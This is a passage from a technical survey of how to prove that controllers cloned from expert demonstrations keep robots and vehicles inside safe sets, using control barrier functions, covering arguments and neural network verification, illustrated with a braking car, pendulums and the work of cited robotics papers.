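Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary, where h = 0, the condition reduces to Nagumo's. With α(h) = γh, it ensures that h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−γt), so h stays positive if it starts positive.

For the car with γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≥ 6(1 − h/v). At 10 metres per second it requires:

| Distance to the wall | h | Least braking |
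|---|---|---|
| 18.33 m | 10 | 0 |
| 13.33 m | 5 | 3 |
| 9.33 m | 1 | 5.4 |
| 8.33 m | 0 | 6 |

If every state has a permitted action that satisfies the inequality, h is a control barrier function. Ames and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, this requirement excludes no set unnecessarily. If a closed and bounded set has a smooth boundary in the sense above, and some suitably smooth controller keeps the system inside the set, then there is an α for which h meets the requirement.

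A controller can violate the barrier condition and still stay inside the safe set C. The expert who coasts until h = 0 and then brakes never leaves C, but just before braking, h is falling at 10 metres per second, while the condition allows it to fall no faster than α(h), which is close to zero. Failing a barrier test therefore does not prove that a controller is unsafe, particularly one that switches abruptly.

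The condition can also help after a disturbance pushes a robot out of C. Outside C, h is negative, so the inequality requires h to rise, and Ames and colleagues prove that the state then returns towards C. But this works only if the robot has actions strong enough to satisfy the inequality. Once the car's stopping distance exceeds its distance to the wall, it would need to brake harder than its limit of 6, so no controller can stop it in time.

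Engineers can learn h from data or enforce the inequality with a safety filter while the robot runs. In both cases, they need a set that the actuators can keep the robot inside.

### When the controller acts in steps

In discrete time, the closed loop must map every state in C to a state in C. Checking only the boundary is no longer enough, because one step can carry the state from the interior of C to outside it without landing on the boundary. Suppose the car's controller acts every 0.1 seconds. At 10 metres per second and 8.5 metres from the wall, h is about 0.17, so the state is inside C. If the car coasts for one step, it is 7.5 metres from the wall and h is about −0.83, so the state is outside C.

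The late-braking expert fails for this reason when its computer checks h only ten times a second. It may find h slightly above zero, coast for another metre before the next check, and then brake too late, hitting the wall at up to about 3.5 metres per second. At the same coasting speed, a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds must therefore do the right thing in every state with h below 1 metre, not just where h = 0.

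Full braking from a state in C still keeps the car in C. One step takes it from (d, 10) to (d − 0.97, 9.4) and leaves h unchanged.

### Why no box works, and why a slanted region can

People often specify safe operation by giving each measured quantity its own range, such as a position within 1 metre of a target and a speed below 1 metre per second. These ranges form a box when plotted against each other. Harapanahalli and Coogan show that such a box can never be forward invariant for a mass that a controller moves by applying a force.

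Let x1 be the position and x2 the velocity, so that

dx1/dt = x2 and dx2/dt = u

At the corner (1, 1) of the box with both coordinates between −1 and 1, the position is at its upper limit and the velocity is 1. The force can change the velocity but does not appear in the equation for x1, so the position passes 1 immediately, however strong the force is. The same problem occurs in any box that allows some nonzero velocity, because a state on the right edge leaves the box if it is moving right, as does a state on the left edge if it is moving left.

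Cutting off two corners solves the problem. Harapanahalli and Coogan's second region is a polytope, a region with flat sides, defined by

|x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1 and |x1 + x2| ≤ 1

It is a hexagon that excludes (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With the controller u = −2x1 − 3x2, one can check its sides by hand:

- On the side x1 = 1, the third inequality forces x2 ≤ 0, so the position does not increase.
- On the side x2 = 1, it forces x1 to lie between −1 and 0, so dx2/dt = −2x1 − 3 is at most −1 and the velocity falls.
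- On the side x1 + x2 = 1, the sum changes at the rate x2 − 2x1 − 3x2 = −2(x1 + x2) = −2, so the state moves inwards.

The other three sides follow by symmetry. At each corner, the conditions for both adjoining sides hold, so the hexagon is forward invariant. Because of the slanted sides, the permitted velocity depends on the position, unlike in a box.

A region with straight sides, containing the states with 0 ≤ v ≤ 12 and v ≤ d/2, also works for the car if the controller applies u = v/2. On the slanted side, d/2 − v changes at the rate −v/2 + u = 0, so the state moves along the side without crossing it. This controller is smooth and never needs more than the available 6. But at 10 metres per second the region requires at least 20 metres, more than twice the 8.33 metres the car needs to stop. A simple shape makes the proof easier but excludes states from which the car could have stayed safe.

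### What the boundary requires of the demonstrations

For a controller that acts continuously, whether a set is invariant depends on its boundary, where dh/dt must be nonnegative at every point. If the closed loop is continuous and dh/dt is negative at one boundary state, it is also negative at nearby boundary states. Trajectories then leave the set through a whole patch of the boundary, and those starting at nearby interior states can leave through it too.

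Careful experts rarely visit the boundary of the viability kernel. Suppose a driver starts 16.67 metres from a wall at 10 metres per second and brakes at a constant 3 metres per second squared, stopping at the wall. At the start, the driver is 8.33 metres further from the wall than the boundary of C at that speed, and reaches the boundary only on coming to rest. The recordings therefore contain no examples of the 6 metres per second squared of braking needed at every moving state on the boundary.

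A network that always outputs 3 fits these recordings perfectly. If it starts on the boundary at 10 metres per second, it hits the wall at 7.1 metres per second. Another network could fit the recordings equally well and brake fully near the boundary, but the demonstrations give no reason to prefer it.

The engineer can instead choose a smaller set, d ≥ v²/6, whose boundary lies along states the driver visits. The network that always outputs 3 keeps the state inside this set, but it has no margin for error at the boundary, where slightly weaker braking takes the state out. Harder braking could still prevent the crash, but the network has no examples of it.

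The boundary is also easier to cover for the car than it usually is. The car's state has two coordinates, so the boundary is a curve, and one braking run from top speed can trace all of it. A robot whose state has six coordinates has a five-dimensional boundary, and each run can trace only a curve within it.

Experts who push a machine to its limits do provide data near the boundary. But in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) point out that a racing controller has little room for error near the boundary, since a deviation in an unsafe direction can leave it unable to satisfy the constraints later.

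Safe demonstrations also don't reveal whether the expert was avoiding only collisions or every state from which a collision is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that the best strategies are the same in both cases, because an expert who avoids collisions must also stay out of states that inevitably lead to one. A method that infers forbidden states from the demonstrations can therefore at best recover the states from which the expert's robot cannot avoid a collision, not the obstacle itself.

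That matters when the robot or the road changes. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, a car at 10 metres per second needs 16.67 metres to stop. At that speed, a state 10 metres from the wall would have been safe in the dry recordings, but on the wet road it leads to a crash. In the other direction, restrictions learned from a sluggish robot make an agile one avoid states it could handle, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

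### What "global" means

Engineers sometimes say that a cloned controller needs a global guarantee instead of one that holds only near the training data. Here "global" means everywhere on the chosen set C. It cannot mean every state, because no controller can keep the car from hitting the wall when it is 5 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second.

Forward invariance therefore guarantees safety only if the car starts inside C. A person who steps out 5 metres ahead can abruptly change the state to one outside C, unless the engineer included such events in the model and kept the car slow enough to deal with them.

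A guarantee on all of C can also be of little use. The set of states in which a car is parked is forward invariant under any controller that leaves the brakes on, but a car confined to that set can't go anywhere. An engineer must choose C large enough for the task and small enough that the controller can keep the car inside it. If the car has to reach a loading bay, C must include a route there with suitable speeds along it.

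### Keeping a set and copying an expert are separate properties

Suppose an expert brakes exactly as hard as the barrier condition with γ = 1 requires, so u = 6(1 − h/v), with negative values replaced by zero. Compare three controllers that approximate this expert while the car moves:

| Controller | Largest action difference | Keeps C? |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the expert's braking | 0.3 | No |
| 6(1 − h/(2v)), or zero if negative | 3 | Yes |
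| Full braking in every state | 6 | Yes |

The first controller copies the expert most closely, but it is the only one that lets the car leave C, because it brakes at 5.7 instead of fully on the boundary. The second starts braking earlier than the expert, so its largest difference from the expert is ten times that of the first, but it keeps the car in C because it brakes fully on the boundary. The third also keeps the car in C, though it stops the car wherever it is.

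The usual training loss penalises an error by its size, regardless of whether it is safe. If a state requires braking of at least 5 and the expert applies 5, outputs of 4.7 and 5.3 have the same squared error, but 4.7 takes the car out of the set and 5.3 takes it further inside. Cao and colleagues criticise behaviour cloning for this and add a loss term that penalises actions whose predicted next state is likely to be unsafe. The term relies on a learned model of the dynamics and a learned classifier of safe states, so it can favour safer errors but does not prove invariance.

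Cosner and colleagues showed in simulation that a network can stay inside a safe set without following the expert's path. Their network balanced a pendulum using a camera image and the pendulum's speed, and the safe set limited the tilt to 45 degrees. The network's trajectories differed considerably from the expert's, yet h never fell below 0.028 in one-second runs from a grid of starting states. The runs are too short and too few to prove that the set is forward invariant.

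## Turning finitely many examples into a guarantee for every state

If the barrier condition holds with some margin at the recorded states, a limit on how fast its value changes across states can ensure that it also holds at the states in between.

### The covering argument

Let q(x) be a quantity that must never be negative, such as dh/dt + α(h) in the barrier condition. Suppose q is at least m at every data point and has Lipschitz constant L. At a distance r from the nearest data point,

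q(x) ≥ m − L r

so q(x) is non-negative as long as r ≤ m/L. The coverage radius of a dataset, written ε here, is the greatest distance from any state in a region to the nearest data point. If ε ≤ m/L, the condition holds throughout the region. With m = 0.1 and L = 2, for example, every state must have a data point within 0.05.

The earlier bound on a network's error near its training data uses the same arithmetic. But here q contains dh/dt, which depends on the dynamics, so the result is about where the robot goes.

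Take the car that brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared, and suppose the expert brakes fully in every recorded state. An engineer wants to certify the states from which braking at 5 would be enough, so h = d − v²/10. With α(h) = h,

q = −v + 6v/5 + h = 0.2v + h

On the boundary, where h = 0, the margin is 2 at 10 metres per second and 0.2 at 1 metre per second. Counting a metre and a metre per second as equal distances, a data point on the boundary certifies a ball of radius about 0.9 at the higher speed and 0.2 at the lower one. The data must therefore be denser where the margin is thinner. (At a standstill the margin is zero, but the brakes hold the car there anyway.)

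For the viability kernel, d ≥ v²/12, the same calculation gives q = h, which is zero along the whole boundary, so no dataset, however dense, can certify that set by covering. The engineer must instead certify a slightly smaller set in which the expert has spare braking capacity.

### Learning a barrier function from expert states

Robey and colleagues used the covering argument to learn h from demonstrations, assuming that the engineer knows the dynamics exactly. Their method uses each recorded action as evidence that a suitable action exists, rather than training a network to copy the expert's actions. While the robot runs, a separate controller picks actions that satisfy the barrier condition for the learned h.

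The method has four steps:

1. Draw a ball of radius ε around each expert state. The union of the balls, D, must lie inside the constraint set S, so the engineer shrinks the balls or drops any state that is too close to an obstacle.
2. Surround D with a thin layer and fill it with sample points labelled unsafe. Many of these points are harmless, but the expert provided no evidence about them. They need no actions, so a computer can generate them.
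3. Find a smooth function h that satisfies the three constraints below.
4. Check that the points are dense enough for the covering argument to extend each constraint to the states in between.

| Constraint at the data points | Density needed | What then holds |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ γ_safe at expert states well inside D | ε ≤ γ_safe / L_h | h ≥ 0 in the balls around those states |
| h ≤ −γ_unsafe at points in the layer | ε_layer < γ_unsafe / L_h | h < 0 throughout the layer |
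| dh/dt + α(h) ≥ γ_dyn at every expert state, using the recorded action | ε ≤ γ_dyn / L_q | every state in D has an action that satisfies the barrier condition |

Here L_h and L_q are the Lipschitz constants of h and of q = dh/dt + α(h), and ε_layer is the coverage radius of the points in the layer.

The third constraint holds the recorded action fixed while the state varies within the ball, so L_q doesn't depend on how sharply the expert's actions change from state to state. If a driver passes a pillar on the left in one run and on the right in the next, the earlier bound on action error becomes useless, but L_q is unaffected.

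Theorem 3.4 combines the three results. The set C = {h ≥ 0} is not empty, it lies inside D and therefore inside S, and h is a valid barrier function on D. The state can get from C to anywhere beyond the layer only by crossing the layer, where h is negative. A sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies the barrier condition therefore keeps the robot in C. A network cloned from the same demonstrations may not satisfy this condition, so the theorem gives it no guarantee.

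The first constraint leaves out expert states near the edge of D because h needs enough distance to fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe. Since the slope of h is at most L_h, that distance is at least (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h, which is more than ε + ε_layer under the density conditions. But a state on an isolated run is only ε from the edge of D, so some point in the layer lies within ε + ε_layer of it. Every state on that run is therefore too close to the layer, and the run cannot be used to certify any states, however finely the computer sampled it. The engineer needs more demonstrations on all sides of the run.

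### The planar experiment

Robey and colleagues checked the theorem's conditions on a system with two state coordinates, each with its own actuator:

dx1/dt = −x1 + (x1² + 1)u1

dx2/dt = −x2 + (x2² + 1)u2

A state is harmless if both coordinates are at most 1. The expert, a control algorithm, followed circles around the origin with radii of about 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33. It also started at radii of 0.47 and 0.13 and moved towards these circles, so the data included recoveries from outside and inside. The points labelled unsafe lay on circles of radius 0.5 and 0.1.

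The coverage radius was 0.0167 for the expert states and 0.033 for the layer. The margins γ_safe, γ_unsafe and γ_dyn were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.01. At an expert state where q equals 0.01, the slope of q can therefore be at most 0.6. The learned h was a weighted sum of 200 fixed functions, so finding the weights is a convex problem that standard software solves reliably.

At every data point, the margin was large enough for the measured slope and coverage radius. But the slopes were measured only at the data points, and the function could be steeper elsewhere in the ball around each point. The difference is probably minor because the balls are small and the function is smooth, but a complete proof would have to bound it.

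The certified set C was a ring between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, inside a region D between about 0.13 and 0.47. The origin is harmless but lies outside C because the expert never went there. Robey and colleagues say the engineer can leave such a hole unlabelled if every path from it to a harmful state passes through C, since a robot that enters C will stay there.

They also started runs outside D, some of them well outside, and these converged to C too. The theorem doesn't cover those runs because the third constraint applies only inside D, so the barrier condition might have no solution elsewhere. Robey and colleagues suggest that the runs converged because h was required to be smooth during training. Recovery is also easy in this system because each actuator can push its coordinate in either direction from any state, whereas a car too close to a wall to stop can't avoid hitting it.

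The method also worked in a simulation of two aircraft with six state coordinates. One set of demonstrations came from a control algorithm started from 400 random states, and another from people playing a browser game. Robey and colleagues then started the aircraft facing each other, and the barrier functions learned from both sets steered them apart in every run shown. These results are evidence from test runs rather than a proof. The function h was a neural network, and training penalised violations of the three constraints without enforcing them. The density check also needs a bound on how fast the network's gradient changes, and the only general method Robey and colleagues knew of was to estimate it from samples.

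### How the number of points grows with the dimension

Covering a region of width r in d dimensions takes on the order of (r/ε)^d points. At the planar experiment's radius, a region of width 1 has 60 intervals along each coordinate:

| State coordinates | Example | Points | Time to record at 100 points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cart's position and speed | 3,600 | 36 seconds |
| 6 | two aircraft in a plane | 5 × 10^10 | 15 years |
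| 14 | angles and speeds of a seven-joint arm | 8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^15 years |

The exact number of points depends on how distance is measured and how the points are arranged, but it grows exponentially with the dimension under any arrangement. Halving the radius multiplies the number of points by 4 in two dimensions, 64 in six and about 16,000 in fourteen.

Robey and colleagues reply that expert behaviour occupies only part of the state space, so the region to cover is much narrower. If a task uses a fifth of each coordinate's range, six coordinates need about 3 million points, which a simulator can supply, but fourteen coordinates still need about 10^15.

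The demonstrated state-action pairs need not come from continuous runs, so an engineer whose expert is an algorithm can query it wherever the data has a gap. Actions that point firmly away from danger are the most useful, because they raise q without making h steeper. An expert that merely avoids leaving the safe set provides little margin, so each ball can cover only a small region.

Varying the density of data points across the state space can also save data. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, with data points at the corners. The barrier function is linear on each triangle. At each corner of a triangle, the condition must hold with a margin proportional to the triangle's size, so large triangles are enough wherever the margin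 is large.

The method also works without a model of the dynamics, given recorded single steps and a known upper bound on how fast the next state changes with the current state and action. On a linear system with two coordinates, the certified set came close to the largest control invariant set. Like the covering argument for the car, the method can't certify a set if the state can only move along the set's boundary.

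Strong and colleagues tested only two-dimensional systems. The standard way of constructing the triangles becomes difficult beyond about six dimensions. Newer algorithms can handle up to 17, but they don't supply the data for the corners.

### Certifying the copied network itself

Cosner and colleagues apply the covering argument to the cloned network, so their guarantee doesn't depend on a separate controller correcting its actions. Their expert is an algorithm that satisfies the barrier condition with a built-in reserve:

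dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + φ‖∇h·g‖² + a + b‖u‖

Here ∇h·g measures how strongly the action affects h. The constants a and b account for the distance between the robot's state and the nearest data point, and φ accounts for errors in the copied action.

If the network's action differs from the expert's action at the nearest data point by at most E, the error can lower dh/dt by up to ‖∇h·g‖E. The reserve φ‖∇h·g‖² outweighs this loss when the action affects h strongly, and the loss is small when the effect is weak, so the shortfall is never more than E²/(4φ). Cosner and colleagues use the looser bound E²/(2φ).

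The error has two parts:

E = M + L(r1 + r2)

M is the network's largest error at the data points, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the sensors and network together. Every state on the boundary of C must have a data point within r1, and r2 is the width of the band around the boundary in which the analysis applies. If φ, a and b are large enough, Theorem 2 states that the network keeps the robot in a slightly larger set:

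C_δ = {x : h(x) ≥ α⁻¹(−E²/(2φ))}

For their simulated pendulum, Cosner and colleagues used φ = 2, α(h) = h and r1 = 0.01. Suppose also that M = 0.05, L = 5 and r2 = 0.01. Then E = 0.05 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.15 and E²/(2φ) ≈ 0.0056, so h never falls below −0.0056 if it starts at or above that value. The theorem also requires the boundary of this larger set to lie within r2 of the original boundary. If h changes by 1 per unit of distance near the boundary, the two boundaries are about 0.0056 apart, which is less than r2.

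A less accurate copy can invalidate this argument, not just enlarge the set. With M = 0.25, the larger set extends beyond the band, and widening the band raises E, which enlarges the set again. For φ = 2, no width satisfies the requirement. The expert would need φ of at least 3, which would make it more cautious near the boundary.

This kind of guarantee is called input-to-state safety. For any disturbance up to a given size, the robot stays in an enlarged version of C, and the enlargement shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. Here the disturbance is the copying error. The enlarged set must still lie within the constraint set S, so the designer has to leave a gap between C and the nearest harmful state.

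### Data on the boundary

Cosner and colleagues need data only near the boundary of C, because a robot must cross the boundary to leave the set. The fraction of points this saves shrinks as the dimension grows. At the planar experiment's radius, covering the faces of a box of width 1 takes 240 points in two dimensions, a fifteenth of the number needed for the whole box. In six dimensions it takes about 9 × 10^9 points, a fifth of the number for the whole box, and in fourteen it takes about 4 × 10^24, nearly half.

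Ordinary demonstrations include few states on the boundary because careful experts rarely go there. Cosner and colleagues therefore placed a grid of states on the boundary, calculated the expert's action at each one, and rendered the image that the camera would see. The grid spacing was 0.01 for the pendulum, which has two state coordinates, and 0.1 for the car, which has three.

This is easy with an algorithmic expert and a simulator. With a human driver, the engineer would have to put a real vehicle on the verge of failure thousands of times and record the driver's reaction. The engineer must also know h and the dynamics beforehand, since the expert's reserve depends on both. Even when both are known, the network is useful because it can work from camera images, whereas the expert algorithm needs the exact state.

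### Errors in the model and in what the camera sees

Robey and colleagues assume exact dynamics and an exactly known state. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, replace both with estimates whose errors have known bounds. Let f̂ and ĝ be the model of the dynamics, with errors of at most Δ_f and Δ_g, and let Δ_x be the largest error in the state estimated from an image. The barrier condition becomes

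∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) + α(h) − ‖∇h‖(Δ_f + Δ_g‖u‖) − KΔ_x ≥ 0

where K limits how fast the rest of the left-hand side changes with the state. For example, if ‖∇h‖ = 1, ‖u‖ = 0.5 and both model errors can reach 0.1, the model must predict that h changes by at least 0.15 per second more favourably than the ordinary condition requires.

The camera error also makes the density requirement stricter. The condition now has the form

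ε + Δ_x ≤ γ_dyn / (L_Y L_q)

where L_Y limits how fast the image changes with the state and L_q how fast the barrier condition changes with the image. Suppose the right-hand side is 0.05. If the camera's estimate can be off by 0.03, the coverage radius must be 0.02 instead of 0.05, which takes about 39 times as many points in four dimensions. If the estimate can be off by 0.05 or more, no finite dataset is enough.

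The theorem also assumes that an image determines the state uniquely, which fails when, for example, a crate is hidden behind a pillar. The bound Δ_x must also hold for every state. If a neural network estimates the position, its error on test images doesn't establish that bound, for the same reason that a small cloning error doesn't establish safety.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on lane keeping in the CARLA driving simulator. They learned h from a conventional controller's driving through one left turn, then used the smallest steering command that satisfied the barrier condition. Most runs stayed close to the conventional controller's performance when the car's exact state was available. On a course that was not in the training data, one run ended in a collision. The theorem rules out a collision for a car that starts in C, so either the car started outside C or one of the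 assumptions failed.

In the camera version, Lindemann and colleagues set all three error bounds to 0.1 and γ_dyn to 0.01. The density condition can then hold only if L_Y L_q is below 0.1, which would require the barrier condition to change very slowly with the state. They acknowledge that satisfying all the constraints may be impossible in practice. Their algorithm therefore lets the engineer decide when the constraints hold well enough for the application, but a proof requires all of them to hold.

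### Accepting violations of bounded size

Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023) argue in *Failing with Grace* that data from robots are seldom as dense near the boundary as these theorems require, and that the necessary Lipschitz constants are hard to obtain. Ahmed and colleagues likewise describe the data available for imitation learning in the field as limited and noisy.

Vlantis and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't rely on the density of the demonstrations. Their method divides the robot's states into box-shaped cells. For each cell, it calculates a range containing every action the network could output there, then uses the known dynamics to calculate a box containing every possible next state. Any part of that box outside the permitted region is a possible violation, and training penalises its volume along with the usual imitation error. The method splits cells with large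 possible violations into smaller ones, which gives tighter estimates, and repeats the process as the network changes.

If no box extends outside the permitted region, that region is forward invariant. Otherwise, the engineer still has a limit on the size of any violation and knows where one could occur. Cells that still exceed the limit at the smallest allowed size are removed from the partition, so the limit applies only to the remaining cells.

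Vlantis and colleagues tried this on a rectangular robot in an H-shaped room, using 500 trajectories from a planning algorithm as demonstrations. After 50 rounds of training and splitting, the possible violations covered a noticeably smaller area but hadn't disappeared. The bounds also apply to only one step. Once a robot slightly crosses the boundary, the next step may take it further, and Vlantis and colleagues leave longer runs to future work.

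Cells remove the need for dense data, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates. The robot had only three, two for position and one for orientation, and a uniform partition would have needed about 14,000 cells. Splitting cells only where necessary reduced this number by roughly 50% to 60% for two of the networks. The main advantage of using cells is that a computer can calculate bounds for a cell without putting a robot there or asking an expert what to do.

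### Inferring what the expert avoided

The methods above label states near the edge of the demonstrations unsafe, whether or not they are dangerous. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) instead works out which states the expert deliberately avoided, by comparing the expert with a reference controller that pursues the task without regard for safety. If the reference controller would drive through a region that the expert goes around, the region is probably dangerous.

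The algorithm first simulates the reference controller and trains a neural network to distinguish the states it reaches from the expert's. In the next round, the simulated robot follows the reference controller except where this would take it into a state the network classifies as forbidden. After several rounds, the first network labels a new set of simulated states, and a second network learns h from those labels.

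The engineer therefore doesn't need to specify the harmful states, which is useful for dangers that are hard to define, such as driving too close to the car in front. But they still need the dynamics, and the two trained networks only approximate the ideal inference that Qadri and colleagues analysed.

Yang and Sibai compared their method with the one by Lindemann and colleagues, which labels expert states unsafe if they appear to lie on the edge of the data. They also trained a version with the correct labels. The table gives the collision rates, where for the pendulum a collision means entering a forbidden state:

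| Task | Edge of the data labelled unsafe | Inferred labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car with fixed speed | 69.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 75.0% | 17.1% | 1.5% |

In a fourth task, a robot that could move in any direction had to pass an obstacle. It never collided under any of the three methods, but it reached its goal in 9.8% of runs when the edge of the data was labelled unsafe and 80.6% when the labels were inferred. Wrong labels can therefore make a robot unsafe or too cautious.

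The data were far too sparse for the covering theorem to apply, so the high collision rates in the first column don't contradict it. The quadrotor has six state coordinates, and its 60 demonstrations contained at most 18,000 states. A grid of 18,000 points would have about five points along each coordinate.

Inferred labels reduce collisions but do not guarantee safety. For the quadrotor, a slower version of the algorithm that retrained h in every round cut the collision rate from 17.1% to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with correct labels. The method also forbids harmless regions that the expert avoids for reasons other than safety. If neither the expert nor the simulated robot visits a dangerous region, the classifier has no data to help it recognise that region.

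## Proving that a trained network keeps a set invariant

The covering argument works outwards from data points, so it needs one close to every state. A proof about the trained network can instead cover a whole region at once. A verifier, a program that proves facts about a network from its weights, first computes a range containing every action the network could output anywhere in the region. It then passes this range through the dynamics and checks that every possible next state is still in the region.

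### An interval the state cannot leave

Take the unstable coordinate from the earlier two-coordinate example:

x_next = 1.2x + u

The expert applies u = −0.7x. Suppose a verifier has proved that the cloned network's output is within 0.05 of −0.7x for every x between −1 and 1. Then

x_next = 1.2x − 0.7x + error = 0.5x + error

Here 0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the error lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so the next state lies in [−0.55, 0.55]. That range is inside [−1, 1], so [−1, 1] is forward invariant.

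Now suppose the verifier keeps only the range of the network's outputs and ignores how they depend on x. The outputs lie in [−0.75, 0.75] and 1.2x lies in [−1.2, 1.2], so the sum lies in [−1.95, 1.95]. This bound is correct but too wide to prove that [−1, 1] is invariant, because it includes the case where the network outputs 0.75 at x = 1, when its actual output there is close to −0.7.

Splitting the interval into equal pieces and bounding each one separately recovers the proof, because x and the network's output vary less within a piece:

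| Pieces | Farthest the next state could be from zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.73 |

Four pieces are enough here. But a region that needs four pieces along every coordinate needs 4,096 in six dimensions and 65,536 in eight.

### Bounding the network's output

Interval bound propagation, the simplest way to bound a network's outputs, works through the network one layer at a time. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. To find the largest possible sum, the verifier takes the upper end of an input's range if its weight is positive and the lower end if its weight is negative. It does the reverse for the smallest sum. If the activation function is increasing, applying it to these two sums gives the range of the unit's output.

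For example, a network with two ReLU units can copy the expert exactly:

π(x) = 0.7 ReLU(−x) − 0.7 ReLU(x) = −0.7x

For x between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so interval bound propagation gives a range of [−0.7, 0.7] for the network's output. This range is correct but ignores how the output depends on x, so it allows a next state as far as 1.9 from zero.

CROWN, a method that Harapanahalli and Coogan use, carries straight lines through the network instead of single numbers. When its input z is between −1 and 1, a ReLU's output lies between the lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. Substituting these lines for the two units gives

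−0.7x − 0.35 ≤ π(x) ≤ −0.7x + 0.35

The network and the expert are identical, but the verifier proves only that they differ by at most 0.35. This bound is still enough to prove the set invariant, because it implies that the next state lies in [−0.85, 0.85]. If the verifier splits the interval at zero, each ReLU is linear on each half, and the bound becomes exact.

Branch and bound automates this splitting. The program bounds the whole region, splits it if the bound is too loose, and repeats this on each piece. It stops when it has proved the property on every piece, found a state that violates it, or run out of time. Davydov also relies on interval bounds tightening as the region shrinks, and uses these bounds to certify that all trajectories of a pendulum under a neural network controller converge towards one another.

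### Training with a stability condition

A verifier can fail on a network that copies its expert well, so some methods build the proof into training. Yin, Seiler and colleagues did this for linear dynamics, x_next = Ax + Bu, in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2020). They look for a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere and decreases along every trajectory in some region around the target. They use the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where the matrix P weights some directions more than others. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid. If V decreases from every state in the ellipsoid except the target, a robot that starts in the ellipsoid stays there.

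The network's tanh units are hard to handle exactly, so Yin and colleagues enclose each one between two lines through the origin. If a unit's input stays between −1 and 1, for example, its output lies between 0.76 and 1 times the input. The proof must work for every function between those lines, which turns the stability condition into a matrix inequality that standard software can solve. Training then minimises

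η1 × imitation error − η2 × log det(P⁻¹)

subject to that inequality. The second term rewards a larger ellipsoid, and a further constraint keeps the ellipsoid inside the constraint set. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the network's weights and adjusting the certificate until the two agree.

Yin and colleagues tested this on a pendulum and a small aircraft, which each have two state coordinates, and on a car's steering, which has four. The networks had two hidden layers of 10 to 16 units. In the steering task, raising η2 from 100 to 500 increased the ellipsoid's volume by about 10%, but the network followed the expert less closely. For the aircraft, both trained networks had larger certified regions than the expert. Slightly less accurate imitation can therefore enlarge the region where a controller is provably stable.

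When training stopped, the network matched the certificate only approximately. For the pendulum and the steering task, the network's transformed weights differed from the certified ones by a norm of between 0.08 and 0.17, but the theorem requires zero. An engineer can remove this difference by freezing the trained network and solving the stability condition again for P alone, which is a convex problem. The method is also limited to small networks. The number of variables in the matrix problem is roughly the square of the number of units, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the units can multiply the computation by about 64.

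### Training with an invariance check

For a continuously acting controller, Nagumo's theorem reduces proving invariance to checking that the state never moves outwards at the region's boundary. Harapanahalli and Coogan apply this to regions with flat sides. For each side, their program computes an upper bound on the state's outward speed anywhere on that side. It uses CROWN's linear bounds on the network's output, which preserve how the control depends on the state. If none of the outward speed bounds is positive, the region is invariant.

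These bounds work on boxes, so the program handles slanted sides by adding a coordinate for each slanted direction. The hexagon from the earlier section on control invariance becomes part of a box with the coordinates x1, x2 and x1 + x2, each between −1 and 1. Since the third coordinate is the sum of the other two, the program can rule out impossible combinations, such as x1 = 1 with x2 = 0.5. It proves inward speeds of at least 0, 1 and 4/3 on the hexagon's three pairs of opposite sides. The true minimums are 0, 1 and 2, so the bound is loose on the slanted sides but still proves invariance.

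Two opposite corners define a box, and the program needs only one evaluation at those corners to check every side. This takes little enough compute to repeat at each training step. The training loss adds a penalty for every side where the bound still allows outward motion, and training stops once no such side remains.

In one experiment, a network learned to imitate a standard controller for a Segway with three state coordinates: tilt, speed and tilt rate. The proof holds even if each of the 11 physical parameters is wrong by up to 2%. Training took 11 seconds after 139 seconds of setup, compared with 2,758 seconds for FI-ODE, an earlier method that samples the boundary of the region. But the certified region had about a hundredth of the volume of FI-ODE's, so it was nearly five times narrower in each direction on average. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect their region is smaller because they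 fix its shape in advance, whereas FI-ODE can adjust the shape during training.

They also trained a controller for a line of vehicles, each with a position and a speed:

| Vehicles | State coordinates | Setup | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 36 s | 7 s |
| 10 | 20 | 64 s | 58 s |
| 16 | 32 | 128 s | 170 s |
| 22 | 44 | 264 s | 408 s |
| 28 | 56 | 478 s | 1,040 s |

The time grows moderately because the work depends on the region's number of sides, 168 for 28 vehicles, rather than on the number of small pieces needed to fill it. The problem is also unusually favourable because each vehicle is a simple mass pushed by its own motor, and the vehicles affect one another only through the network's measurements. The network did not have to imitate an expert, so training could produce any actions that made the proof work.

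### Finding a set for a finished controller

A regulator who receives a finished controller can't keep retraining it until a proof succeeds. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) leaves the controller unchanged and searches for a set that it already keeps invariant. The paper's controllers came from reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error, but the search uses only the finished network and the system's dynamics, so it could also start from a network cloned from demonstrations.

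The difficulty is the shape of the set. Verifiers work best on boxes, while the invariant sets of a complicated system are usually slanted or curved. A change of coordinates can help. Consider again the mass with position x1 and velocity x2, under the controller u = −2x1 − 3x2. If y1 = 2x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 + x2, the closed loop becomes

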